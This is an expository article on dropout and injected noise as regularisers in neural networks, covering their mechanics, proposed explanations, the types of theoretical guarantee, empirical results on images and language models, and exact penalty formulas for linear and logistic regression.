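# Dropout and injected noise as regularisers in deep networks: what the theory guarantees and why it is hard to prove

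## What are dropout and injected noise, and what would count as a guarantee?

Dropout is a method for training neural networks that switches off a random selection of the network's units at every training step. It is a form of noise injection, which means adding random numbers to a network's inputs, internal signals or weights during training, or multiplying them by random numbers. Practitioners use these methods mainly as regularisers, which are changes to training intended to improve performance on data the network has not seen. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), and *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) gave the full account.

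### Networks, training and overfitting

In its simplest form a neural network is a chain of layers, each made of many units. A unit takes the outputs $h_j$ of the layer below, forms a weighted sum, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\varphi$, the activation function:

$$z_i = \sum_j w_{ij} h_j + b_i, \qquad h_i' = \varphi(z_i).$$

A common choice is the ReLU, $\varphi(z) = \max(z, 0)$. Training adjusts the weights and biases, together written $w$, so that the output $f_w(x)$ comes close to the right answer $y$ on $n$ known examples. A loss function $\ell$ scores each error, and the average score is the training loss:

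$$L_S(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f_w(x_i), y_i).$$

Stochastic gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, it picks a small random batch of examples and computes the gradient $g$ of the batch's average loss. The gradient points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest, so the algorithm moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, $w \leftarrow w - \eta g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

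The population risk $L_D(w)$, the expected loss on a fresh example from the same source, is what matters in use. The generalisation gap is $L_D(w) - L_S(w)$. Because the source is unknown, experimenters can't compute $L_D$ exactly and instead estimate it on held-out test data. A network with low training loss and a large gap has overfitted, meaning that it has learned patterns that exist in the sample by accident. Underfitting is the opposite failure, in which the training loss is high. Large networks have ample capacity to overfit. One of the networks that Srivastava and colleagues trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits had more than 65 million parameters, over a thousand per image.

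### The dropout algorithm

The dropout rate $p$ is the probability that a unit is off in a given training step, so the keep probability is $1-p$. Srivastava and colleagues and several later papers use $p$ for the keep probability, so $p$ and $1-p$ are swapped in their formulas. One training step works as follows.

1. For each example in the batch, draw a mask: for every unit $j$ independently, $m_j = 0$ with probability $p$ and $m_j = 1$ with probability $1-p$.
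2. Run the network forward, replacing each output $h_j$ by $\tilde h_j = m_j h_j/(1-p)$ before it enters the next layer.
3. Compute the loss and its gradient through this thinned network. Weights into or out of a switched-off unit receive a zero gradient from that example.
4. Average the gradients over the batch and update the weights.

The next training step uses new masks. After training, the full network makes predictions without masks or rescaling. Srivastava and colleagues often found that $p = 0.5$ for hidden units and $p = 0.2$ for inputs worked best. Drawing a separate mask for each example also matters. In *Regularization of Neural Networks using DropConnect*, Wan, Zeiler and colleagues (2013) found that sharing one mask across a batch of 128 examples did not provide enough regularisation for DropConnect, a close relative of dropout.

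The division by $1-p$ keeps the average signal the same with and without noise. For a single unit with output $h$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde h] = (1-p)\cdot\frac{h}{1-p} + p\cdot 0 = h.$$

With $h = 3$ and $p = 0.25$, the next layer receives 4 three times out of four and 0 otherwise, which averages to 3. The original version did not scale the kept outputs during training and instead multiplied the weights by the keep probability at test time. The two versions are equivalent if the learning rate and initial weights are adjusted to match.

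The mean also survives the next weighted sum, because that sum is linear in $\tilde h$. It does not survive the activation function. Wan and colleagues give a one-line counterexample: if $z$ follows a standard normal distribution, the ReLU of its mean is 0, but the mean of its ReLU is $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.4$. So in a network with hidden layers above the noise, the full network at test time is only an approximation to the average of the noisy ones. (Dropout also changes the variance of the signal, and in a single layer that variance turns into an exact penalty on the weights.)

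### Relatives of dropout

Other methods put the randomness elsewhere.

- DropConnect, which Wan and colleagues proposed, removes single weights instead of whole units. A layer with input $v$ computes $\varphi((M \odot W)v)$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and each $M_{ij}$ is 0 with probability $p$.
- Stochastic depth removes whole blocks of layers. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, applied it to residual networks, in which each block adds its result to its own input: $H_\ell = \mathrm{ReLU}(b_\ell F_\ell(H_{\ell-1}) + H_{\ell-1})$, with $b_\ell = 0$ with probability $p_\ell$. They let $p_\ell$ rise linearly with depth to 0.5, so that a network of 54 blocks trained with about 40 on average, and multiplied $F_\ell$ by $1-p_\ell$ at test time.
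- Gaussian noise on activations replaces the on-off mask by a continuous one, $\tilde h_j = h_j(1 + \sigma\varepsilon_j)$ with $\varepsilon_j$ standard normal. Setting $\sigma^2 = p/(1-p)$ matches the mean and variance of dropout at rate $p$.
- Gradient noise leaves the forward pass alone and perturbs the update, $g_t \leftarrow g_t + N(0, \sigma_t^2)$. Neelakantan, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks*, shrank the noise over time by $\sigma_t^2 = c/(1+t)^{0.55}$, with $c$ between 0.01 and 1.
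- Label noise corrupts the answers afresh at each step. In regression the target becomes $y + Z$ with $Z$ of mean zero, the setting of *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019). In two-class problems the label $y = \pm 1$ flips sign with a small probability $q$.
- Stochastic activations draw the activation function itself at random. A unit applies $\varphi_{\text{alt}}$ with probability $q$ and its usual $\varphi$ otherwise, in the general form that Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner (2026), in *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation*, use. Dropout is the special case in which $\varphi_{\text{alt}}$ is zero everywhere, up to the rescaling.

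Not all of these methods are meant as regularisers. In *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) switch language models at random between the ReLU and a smoother function, the SiLU, for negative inputs. They do this to get around the ReLU's zero gradient there, and contrast it with dropout's aim of avoiding overfitting. Sarhangzadeh and colleagues keep the switching on at prediction time and treat disagreement between repeated passes as a measure of uncertainty. Gradient noise can lower the training loss as well as the test loss, which Neelakantan and colleagues attribute to better exploration of the weights. A noisy method may therefore do better on test data because it fits the training data better, rather than because it narrows the generalisation gap.

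### Two explanations from the inventors

The first explanation of dropout is that it prevents co-adaptation, a term from the 2012 paper's title. In ordinary training, the gradient adjusts each unit given what all the others currently do, so units can come to correct one another's mistakes in complex combinations. Srivastava and colleagues hypothesise that these combinations fit the training set but fail on new data, and that dropout prevents them by making the presence of other units unreliable. They compare this to a theory of sexual reproduction, which breaks up sets of genes that work only together and so favours genes that work in many combinations.

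Their direct evidence is more limited than the idea's popularity might suggest. They trained two autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input) on handwritten digits, each with 256 hidden units, one with dropout at $p = 0.5$ and one without. Individual units in the dropout network detected edges, strokes and spots, while those in the other seemed to detect nothing meaningful. But the two networks reconstructed test images about equally well. The experiment shows that dropout changes the features, but not whether this change is why dropout improves generalisation.

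Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, found better support for the co-adaptation explanation in a model simple enough to solve. A network with two hidden units learns from noisy labels generated by a one-unit "teacher" network. With $p = 0.32$, the errors in the two units' weights became less correlated and partly cancelled. The population risk fell, even though each unit matched the teacher less well. The model differs from practice in one large respect, which is that every training step uses a fresh example, so there is no fixed training set to memorise.

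The other explanation is model averaging. Averaging the predictions of many different networks nearly always helps, but training them separately takes a lot of computation. A network with $N$ droppable units contains $2^N$ thinned networks, one per mask, all sharing the same weights. Dropout trains a random few of them for one step each, and the full network is used at test time to approximate their average.

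The stand-in is exact in one case, when dropout acts only on the units that feed a softmax output layer. This layer gives class $k$ a probability proportional to $e^{s_k}$, where the score $s_k$ is a weighted sum of those units. The geometric mean of $e^{s_k}$ over all masks, weighted by their probabilities, is $e^{\mathbb{E}[s_k]}$. Because the scores are linear in the mask, $\mathbb{E}[s_k]$ is the full network's score. The full network therefore predicts the normalised geometric mean of the thinned networks' predictions. This equality fails if another nonlinear layer lies between the dropped units and the softmax.

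For deeper networks, Srivastava and colleagues checked the approximation on handwritten digits by sampling thinned networks and averaging their predictions. It took about 50 samples to match the full network, and more samples gave a gain well within one standard deviation. This is good evidence for the approximation, but not that averaging is why dropout works, since the thinned networks share all their weights and none is trained on its own. Both explanations are best treated as hypotheses.

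### Five different claims

Papers on noise and generalisation prove several kinds of theorem, and readers (and sometimes abstracts) slide from one to another.

**Noise equals a known penalty.** Averaging the training loss over the injected noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{noise}}[L_S(w; \text{noise})] = L_S(w) + P(w),$$

and $P(w)$ is the explicit penalty. Each actual step, however, follows the gradient for one draw of the noise. Its deviation from the average gradient is the update noise, and the effect of that deviation on where training ends up is implicit regularisation. The two can come apart completely. With label noise in regression under squared loss, $P(w)$ is the variance of $Z$, a constant, so any regularising effect must come from the update noise. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, identify that effect as a second kind of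 penalty, one that favours flat minima: solutions whose loss changes little under small changes of the weights. Knowing the penalty does not settle whether it helps on new data. As Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, notes, it is easy to construct flatter solutions that generalise no better.

**Training converges.** This kind of theorem guarantees that the training loss falls below any chosen level, or that the weights approach a point where the gradient of some objective is zero. The network may still predict badly. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, analyse a two-layer network trained on artificial data that combines a weak signal with strong random noise. Ordinary gradient descent makes the training loss arbitrarily low, but the network still misclassifies at least 24% of new examples.

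**The generalisation gap is bounded.** A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits the gap, on average or with high probability over the draw of the training set. The difficulty is that the trained weights depend on that same training set, so the law of large numbers for one fixed function does not apply. The classical way round it is uniform convergence: show that training loss and population risk are close for *every* function in a class at once, which covers whichever one training selects. Rademacher complexity measures whether the class is small enough for this. Give the $n$ training inputs random labels $\sigma_i = \pm 1$ by coin flips, and ask how well the best function in the class $\mathcal{F}$ can match them:

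$$R_S(\mathcal{F}) = \frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\big(\sigma_1 f(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n f(x_n)\big)\Big].$$

For classifiers with outputs $\pm 1$, a class holding a single function scores 0 and a class that can reproduce every labelling scores 1. If $R$ is the average of $R_S$ over training sets, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $f$ in the class has

$$L_D(f) \le L_S(f) + R + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

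where the loss is the share of mistakes. When $R$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, uniform convergence follows. When $R$ is near 1, the right-hand side is at least about 1, and no classifier can be wrong more than 100% of the time. Such a bound is vacuous: true, and empty. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) gives this as the expected case for deep networks, and Wilson recounts the well-known experiment behind the worry, in which convolutional networks fitted images with random labels. Vacuity belongs to the bound, though, and another method may do better on the same network. Wilson cites a bound of a different type that caps the error of a network with millions of parameters at 16.6% on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image benchmark.

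A small gap also does not imply a small risk. Wan and colleagues bound the Rademacher complexity of a dropout network by a quantity proportional to $1-p$. At $p = 1$ this bound is zero because the input no longer affects the output, so the network has no gap but is useless. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) make the general point in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that uniform convergence can rule out overfitting but not underfitting.

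**Noise does better than no noise.** This is what practitioners usually want to know, and proving it takes an upper bound on the risk with noise and a lower bound on the risk without it. Two upper bounds are not enough, because the noise-free network's risk may be far below its upper bound. Huang and colleagues prove both bounds in their artificial setting. Plain gradient descent has an error of at least 24%, while randomly flipping a small share of labels at each step reduces the error to at most $2\exp(-Cd/n^2)$, where $d$ is the input dimension, $n$ is the number of training examples and $C$ is a constant. With the flipping, the training loss stays well above zero. The theorem requires $d$ to be at least of order $n^2$, which means far more dimensions than examples.

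**Predictions are certified against adversarial inputs.** An adversarial input is one that somebody has changed slightly to make the network err. Population risk is an average over natural data, so it can be low even when such inputs exist near almost every example. Training on random perturbations does not by itself prevent this, because an attacker picks the worst perturbation rather than a typical one. A certificate is a proof that no change to one particular input $x$ within some distance, called the certified radius, alters the prediction. The prediction can still be wrong, even when the certified radius is large.

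## How much do dropout and noise help when measured?

Dropout cut test errors by 14 to 35% on several image benchmarks of the early 2010s, but language models that see each piece of text only once perform better without it. When noise lowers the test loss, it can do so by improving optimisation (a lower training loss) or generalisation (a smaller gap between training and test loss). Some researchers instead use noise to make predictions with less compute or to estimate uncertainty better.

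### The original dropout experiments

The best-known figures from Srivastava and colleagues are for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. The error is 1.60% for an older network without dropout, which has two layers of 800 units, and 1.35% for the first dropout network, which has three layers of 1,024. Further changes reduce it to 0.95%. A fairer test uses the same network with three hidden layers throughout and changes only the regulariser, with settings tuned on validation data.

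| Regulariser | MNIST test error |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1.62% |
| Weight decay and a sparsity penalty | 1.55% |
| Max-norm | 1.35% |
| Dropout and weight decay | 1.25% |
| Dropout and max-norm | 1.05% |

Weight decay here is a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Max-norm caps the length of the weight vector entering each unit. Dropout removes 0.37 points of error in the first case and 0.30 in the second, which is 37 and 30 fewer mistakes on the test set. That would be thin evidence on its own. More convincing is a run of six architectures, all at the same settings, in which the test errors with and without dropout formed two separate clusters. Networks of this size can fit the training digits almost perfectly without dropout, so the improvement has to come from a narrower gap. (These runs switch on the explicit penalty and the update noise together, so they can't tell which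 of the two helps.)

The gains on colour photographs were larger in absolute terms. The middle column gives the error with dropout in the fully connected layers only, where every unit connects to every unit of the layer below.

| Data | No dropout | Fully connected layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 3.95% | 3.02% | 2.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.98% | 14.32% | 12.61% |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.48% | 41.26% | 37.20% |

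The CIFAR-10 baseline is another group's network, so that row does not isolate the effect of dropout. The dropout networks also used max-norm regularisation, which may account for part of the difference.

The best-known result for dropout, on ImageNet, is also the weakest evidence that dropout itself helps. A convolutional network with dropout won the 2012 competition with a top-5 error of about 16%, against about 26% for the best methods built on hand-designed features. (Top-5 error is the share of images whose correct label is not among the five the model ranks most likely.) Srivastava and colleagues report no run of that network without dropout, so the ten-point gap reflects the combined effect of everything that differed between the methods.

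The exact distribution of the noise seems to matter little. Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as dropout gave 0.95% error on MNIST against dropout's 1.08%, and 12.5% against 12.6% on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten random seeds. This counts against any explanation that requires units to be set exactly to zero. The amount of noise matters more. With the layer widths fixed, test error was roughly flat for dropout rates between 0.2 and 0.6, and both test and training error rose at much higher rates. Part of this rise comes from lost capacity, since wider layers reduced the error from 2.7% to 1.7% at a dropout rate of $p = 0.9$.

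In the experiment most relevant to theory, Srivastava and colleagues trained the same network on between 100 and 50,000 digits. Dropout gave no improvement at 100 or 500 examples. Above that, the gain grew to a peak and then declined. They suggest that the network can memorise a tiny training set despite the noise, and that overfitting is no longer much of a problem with a very large one. This is plausible, but they used the same dropout rates for every size, and a different rate might have helped at 500.

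The lower threshold, as a number of training examples, also doesn't carry over to other data. On a genetics task with only 2,932 training examples, a dropout network scored 567 bits on a measure of prediction quality, compared with 440 for an earlier network with early stopping. A Bayesian neural network, which averages over many weight settings in proportion to how well they fit the data, did better still at 623. With about 200,000 news articles for training, dropout reduced a classifier's error only from 31.05% to 29.62%.

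### Gradient noise and hard optimisation problems

Adding noise to the gradient helps mostly where training is difficult. Neelakantan and colleagues trained a network with 20 hidden layers of 50 units on MNIST, using plain stochastic gradient descent and their shrinking noise schedule with $c = 0.01$. They ran each setting 40 times, 20 at each of two learning rates.

| Starting weights | Best accuracy, no noise | Best, with noise | Average, no noise | Average, with noise |
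|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude random | 89.9% | 96.7% | 43.1% | 52.7% |
| Crude random, clipped gradient | 95.7% | 97.0% | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Carefully scaled random, clipped gradient | 97.4% | 97.2% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| All zero, clipped gradient | 11.4% | 94.5% | 10.1% | 49.7% |

Injected noise helps less as the initial weights improve, and it doesn't help at all once they are scaled properly. It also gave no benefit in a network with 5 layers. In the extreme case where all the weights start at zero, every hidden unit outputs zero and no gradient reaches the weights, so only a random push can start training. Dropout did not help with the crude initialisation, and its best run reached 11.3% accuracy, barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

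The same pattern appeared in Neural Programmer, a network that answers questions about tables by choosing a sequence of arithmetic and logical operations. Neelakantan and colleagues tried 72 settings, each from 3 starting points. Of these 216 runs, 1 reached perfect test accuracy without noise, 9 did with gradient noise and none did with dropout. On a harder version with five columns of numbers, gradient noise raised accuracy from 95.3% to 98.7%, and noise and dropout together reached 99.2%. But on tables with text entries, the combination (97.3%) did worse than dropout alone (99.1%), so combining the two is not always better than using one.

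In one of these experiments, adding gradient noise to a question-answering network with an external memory lowered the training error from 10.5% to 9.6% and the validation error from 19.5% to 16.6%. Of the 2.9-point fall in validation error, 0.9 points came from better fitting and 2.0 from a narrower gap between training and validation error. With a better two-stage training procedure, noise lowered the validation error only from 10.9% to 10.8%, and the gap widened slightly. Gradient noise can therefore narrow the gap, but in these experiments it did so only when the training procedure was poor.

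### Language models that see their data once

Dropout can also help a network fit its training data, if it is turned off early enough. In *Dropout Reduces Underfitting*, Zhuang Liu, Zhiqiu Xu and colleagues (2023) showed that image classifiers that had been underfitting reached a lower final training loss when dropout was used only in the first part of training. The benefit shrank when dropout stayed on throughout. Their explanation is that early dropout aligns the gradients of different batches more closely with each other and with the gradient of the whole training set.

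Large language models are a natural place to look for this effect, because they often make a single pass over their training text. Under that regime there is almost no gap to close. The weights $w_t$ at step $t$ do not depend on the next example, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(f_{w_t}(x_{t+1}), y_{t+1})] = L_D(w_t),$$

and the loss on each new batch is already an unbiased estimate of the population risk (apart from duplicated text). Any effect of dropout on test loss then has to come from how well and how fast the model learns.

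Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, found that dropout made language models worse when they were pretrained for a single epoch. They trained BERT, which fills in masked words, and two sizes of Pythia (160 million and 1.4 billion parameters), which predict the next word. The main comparisons were between no dropout and dropout with $p = 0.1$ for BERT and $p = 0.3$ for Pythia. Without dropout, both kinds of model had a lower loss on held-out text. Pythia also did better on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence of a pair the higher probability. BERT did better on SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark, and marginally better on MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. For SQuAD and MNLI, all models were fine-tuned with dropout for several passes over a smaller dataset, so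 the comparison is only of dropout in pretraining.

Early dropout, applied only for the first 35% of training, was also worse than no dropout. This does not refute the 2023 result for images, because the models, the data and the number of passes over the data all differ, and the experiment tested only one cut-off. In a further sweep on the larger Pythia model, $p = 0.15$ did less damage than $p = 0.3$, but the model still learned more slowly and less stably than without dropout.

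Dropout may have needed more training time or different settings to help in Houjun Liu and colleagues' study. Srivastava and colleagues reported that dropout networks take two to three times as long to train, and recommended wider layers and much higher learning rates, but Liu and colleagues changed only the dropout. This matters less in practice, because more steps in a single pass require more text, but it does matter for theory. The study doesn't establish that dropout must hurt whenever data are fresh, and Mori and Mignacco's two-unit model is a counterexample, since it gained from dropout on fresh examples.

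### Training that repeats scarce text

Overfitting returns when text is scarce and a model trains on it many times. The best-tested remedy so far is weight decay, which in current language-model training shrinks every weight slightly at each step, $w \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)w$, usually with $\lambda = 0.1$.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and tuned the rest of the training. At the usual weight decay, adding more passes over the data or more parameters eventually raised the validation loss. The best weight decay $\lambda$ was much higher than usual, at 0.8 for a model of 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for 600 million and 1.4 billion. With these values, the loss fell steadily as models grew. The 1.4-billion-parameter model matched the loss that the standard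 recipe would reach with about 2.1 times as much text.

Kim and colleagues also averaged the outputs of three separately trained 300-million-parameter models. This ensemble had a lower loss than they extrapolated for a single, infinitely large regularised model, so averaging helps a lot when data are scarce. This gives some support to the model-averaging explanation of dropout, but the ensemble's members were trained independently, unlike dropout's thinned networks.

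Why should the best strength depend so much on repetition? Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, fitted a formula that gives a fairly direct answer. For a model with $N$ parameters that makes $R$ extra passes over $U$ unique tokens, the simplest version of the predicted loss is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{(U(1+R))^\beta} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}.$$

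The first term is the unpredictability of language, the second is the loss added by a model that is too small, and the third is the loss added by too little training. The last term is the overfitting penalty, which grows with repetition and with the ratio of parameters to unique data. Raising the weight decay $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the coefficient $P$ by about 70%, but it also raised the loss for a single pass at every compute budget. In a single pass, $R = 0$ and the overfitting term is zero, so the regulariser raises the loss without any overfitting to reduce. The same trade-off would explain why dropout hurts in a single pass, but Lovelace and colleagues varied only weight decay and did not estimate dropout's effect on $P$.

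Token masking is the closest relative of dropout with a direct test in this regime. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, replaced random tokens in the input $x$ by a mask marker, giving a corrupted copy $\tilde x$, and trained on both:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}}(x) + 0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}}(\tilde x).$$

Xu and colleagues masked a share of the tokens in each sequence, drawn uniformly between 0 and 50%. The baseline already had strong weight decay, tuned for each model size. On 100 million unique tokens, masking lowered the validation loss for every model size and all five matched seeds. The gain was about 0.006 for the 72-million-parameter model and 0.03 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model (3.347 to 3.317). With 200 to 400 million tokens, they estimate that masking helps about as much as training on 1.3 times as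 much unique text. Masking needs a second forward pass per batch, but extra computation alone is unlikely to explain the gain, since they had already tuned the baseline's number of passes over the data.

The gain from masking is consistent but small next to that of weight decay. For a 257-million-parameter model, strong weight decay with a retuned learning rate lowered the loss from 3.88 to 3.42, and adding masking lowered it to 3.40. The most striking downstream result, a rise from 45% to 55% on the yes-or-no benchmark BoolQ, is weak evidence because the baseline scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

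These experiments don't isolate the effect of dropout, because Xu and colleagues kept it at $p = 0.1$ in every run. Their results show that masking adds something to weight decay and dropout combined, but not whether dropout itself adds anything to well-tuned weight decay. Testing that would take fairly little compute.

### Random activation functions

Randomness also enters modern networks through the activation function, sometimes only as a way of deriving it. The GELU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced in *Gaussian Error Linear Units* (2016), starts from a mask whose keep probability depends on the input. Let $m = 1$ with probability $\Phi(z)$ and $m = 0$ otherwise, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Then

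$$\mathrm{GELU}(z) = \mathbb{E}[m z] = z\,\Phi(z).$$

The random mask used to derive the GELU keeps an input of 1 with probability 84% and an input of $-1$ with probability 16%, whereas dropout keeps both with the same probability $1-p$. The GELU is deterministic because the network uses the average over masks instead of sampling one. Replacing $\Phi$ with the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ gives the SiLU, $z\sigma(z)$. Lomeli and colleagues, who point this out, also tried training with the random mask, but it did not work very well in preliminary experiments. The success of these functions is therefore not evidence that the noise in their derivation helps.

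The randomised leaky ReLU does use noise. It leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small slope, which is random during training and fixed at an average value for prediction.

Lomeli and colleagues, at Meta, use their random switch in a three-step procedure to get a fast model that also trains well. ReLU outputs exact zeros, which let a processor skip work, but SiLU trains better.

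1. For most of training, the switch is on and picks the SiLU with probability $q$. Positive inputs bypass it and always go through the same function.
2. For the last 5 to 10% of steps, the ReLU takes over completely.
3. The finished model makes its predictions with the ReLU.

The results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with $q = 0.3$ and a final ReLU phase of 5%, were as follows.

| Training | Prediction | Training loss | Validation loss | Zero activations |
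|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | SiLU | 2.105 | 2.122 | about 0% |
| ReLU | ReLU | 2.140 | 2.161 | 94.8% |
| Random, then ReLU | ReLU | 2.120 | 2.138 | 88.5% |

The random switch recovers more than half of the ReLU's disadvantage. Nearly all of the improvement in validation loss (0.023) also appears in the training loss (0.020), so the gain is in optimisation. A model with 3 billion parameters behaved the same way. The final phase is essential, because without it the smaller model's validation loss with the ReLU was 2.305. At 90% zeros, the larger model generated text about 1.65 times as fast on a single CPU core. Graphics processors, which run most large models, are harder to speed up this way because they must spread the work evenly over many parallel threads.

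### Noise as a measure of uncertainty

Sarhangzadeh and colleagues measure uncertainty by random switching, taking the variance across five passes per input. They compare this with Monte Carlo dropout, which does the same with dropout masks, and with an ensemble of five separately trained networks. On CIFAR-10, they also test whether the uncertainty score can pick out images from a different dataset, SVHN. The AUC in the table is the chance that an SVHN image gets a higher score than a CIFAR-10 image.

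| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.5% | 0.011 | 84.2% |
| Five-network ensemble | 94.9% | 0.009 | 91.9% |
| Random activations | 94.6% | 0.009 | 95.1% |

Calibration error is the average mismatch between a network's confidence and its accuracy. Random switching needs only one trained network, but it needs five passes per prediction instead of one. On MiniImageNet, a harder set of photographs, its accuracy was 66.9%, compared with the ensemble's 70.5%. The comparison doesn't include a plain network with a single noise-free pass, so it supports a claim about uncertainty estimates but is little evidence of whether the noise improves generalisation.

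### The pattern by data regime

The best predictors of whether dropout helps are how often a model trains on the same examples and how large it is relative to the dataset. Large networks that make many passes over a moderate amount of labelled data gain the most, and the gain is in generalisation. This finding has the most support, with results on images, speech, text and genetics, although most of the figures above come from dropout's inventors and from networks that are now old. The claim that dropout stops helping on very small datasets is based on one experiment with digits.

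The only evidence that dropout hurts in a single pass over plentiful text comes from one study of models up to 1.4 billion parameters. Practice is consistent with that result, since BERT and GPT-2 used a dropout rate of 0.1, while the report on the later LLaMA models mentions no dropout. For repeated text, three groups agree that weight decay should be far stronger than usual, and one of them finds a further, smaller gain from masking tokens. Older image results suggest that dropout should also help with repeated text, but that is an extrapolation.

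## What can be proved exactly for a single layer?

With a single layer of weights, dropout's explicit penalty has an exact formula, because the mask affects the output only through one weighted sum. In linear regression the penalty makes dropout a form of ridge regression, which adds a multiple of the squared weights to the loss. In classification the penalty takes a less familiar form and can favour quite different solutions from those of ridge regression. Both results describe the loss averaged over all masks. Training draws one mask at a time, though, and even in linear regression the weights need not settle at the minimum of that average.

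### Linear regression

A linear regression predicts $y$ by the weighted sum $s = \sum_j x_j\beta_j$. Dropout on the inputs replaces each $x_j$ by $\tilde x_j = m_j x_j/(1-p)$, which has mean $x_j$ and variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde x_j) = (1-p)\frac{x_j^2}{(1-p)^2} - x_j^2 = \frac{p}{1-p}\,x_j^2.$$

The masks are independent, so the variances of the terms $\tilde x_j\beta_j$ add up to the variance of the noisy output $\tilde s$. For any random $\tilde s$ with mean $s$, the expected squared error is $(y-s)^2$ plus the variance of $\tilde s$. Hence

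$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\tilde s)^2\big] = \Big(y - \sum_j x_j\beta_j\Big)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j x_j^2\beta_j^2.$$

Suppose $x = (1, 2)$, $\beta = (1, 1)$, $y = 3$ and $p = 0.5$. Without noise, the output is 3 and the loss is 0. With dropout, the first feature contributes 0 or 2 and the second 0 or 4, so the outputs 0, 2, 4 and 6 are equally likely. The squared errors are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which average 5. This matches the formula, which gives $0 + 1 \times (1 + 4) = 5$.

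The weights $(1, 1)$ fit this example perfectly but don't minimise the dropout loss. The minimum is at $\beta = (1, 0.5)$, where the four outputs are 0, 2, 2 and 4 and the average loss is 3. The full model then predicts 2 instead of 3, so dropout gives a single solution that doesn't fit the example, although infinitely many other weights do. Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber (2024) prove in *Dropout Regularization Versus ℓ2-Penalization in the Linear Model* that this shrinkage of the predictions occurs in general when there are more features than examples.

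Over a whole training set, the penalty is $\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j \beta_j^2 \sum_i x_{ij}^2$. Unlike the usual ridge penalty, it doesn't change if somebody measures a feature in metres instead of kilometres, because the weight changes in the opposite direction. It also grows with the number of examples. The consequence is easiest to see with one feature:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i x_i^2} = (1-p)\,\hat\beta_{\mathrm{LS}},$$

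where $\hat\beta_{\mathrm{LS}}$ is the ordinary least-squares solution. Dropout shrinks the weight by the factor $1-p$, whether there are ten examples or ten million.

Whether the shrinkage helps has an exact answer in this case. Suppose that $\hat\beta_{\mathrm{LS}}$ is right on average, with variance $v$ around the true weight $\beta^*$. The dropout solution has expected squared error $(1-p)^2v + p^2\beta^{*2}$, which is smaller than $v$ exactly when

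$$p\,\beta^{*2} < (2-p)\,v.$$

At $p = 0.5$, dropout gives a lower error than no dropout if $v$ is more than a third of $\beta^{*2}$. This condition compares the actual errors rather than upper bounds on them. Since $v$ falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$, any fixed dropout rate does worse than no dropout once $n$ is large enough.

Papers can seem to disagree about which dropout rate regularises most because they write the penalty in terms of different weights. Baldi and Sadowski's *Understanding Dropout* derives the same kind of penalty and notes that it is largest at a rate of 0.5. The paper uses the original version of dropout, which does not divide by $1-p$, so the penalty is proportional to $p(1-p)w_j^2$. Prediction uses the weights $\beta_j = (1-p)w_j$, and in terms of these the factor is again $p/(1-p)$, which keeps growing with $p$.

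### Logistic regression

*Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) extended the calculation to generalised linear models. The loss in these models is $A(s) - ys$ plus a term that doesn't involve the weights, where $A$ is a convex function of the score $s = \sum_j x_j\beta_j$. Linear regression has $A(s) = s^2/2$. Logistic regression, which predicts a label $y$ of 0 or 1, has $A(s) = \ln(1+e^s)$ and gives label 1 the probability $\pi = 1/(1+e^{-s})$.

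Dropout leaves the mean of the score unchanged, so the term $ys$ is the same on average with and without noise. Only $A$ contributes to the penalty:

$$P(\beta) = \sum_i \Big(\mathbb{E}[A(\tilde s_i)] - A(s_i)\Big).$$

This penalty is a sum over examples, so dividing it by $n$ gives the penalty on the average loss. It contains no labels, and it can't be negative because the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average (Jensen's inequality).

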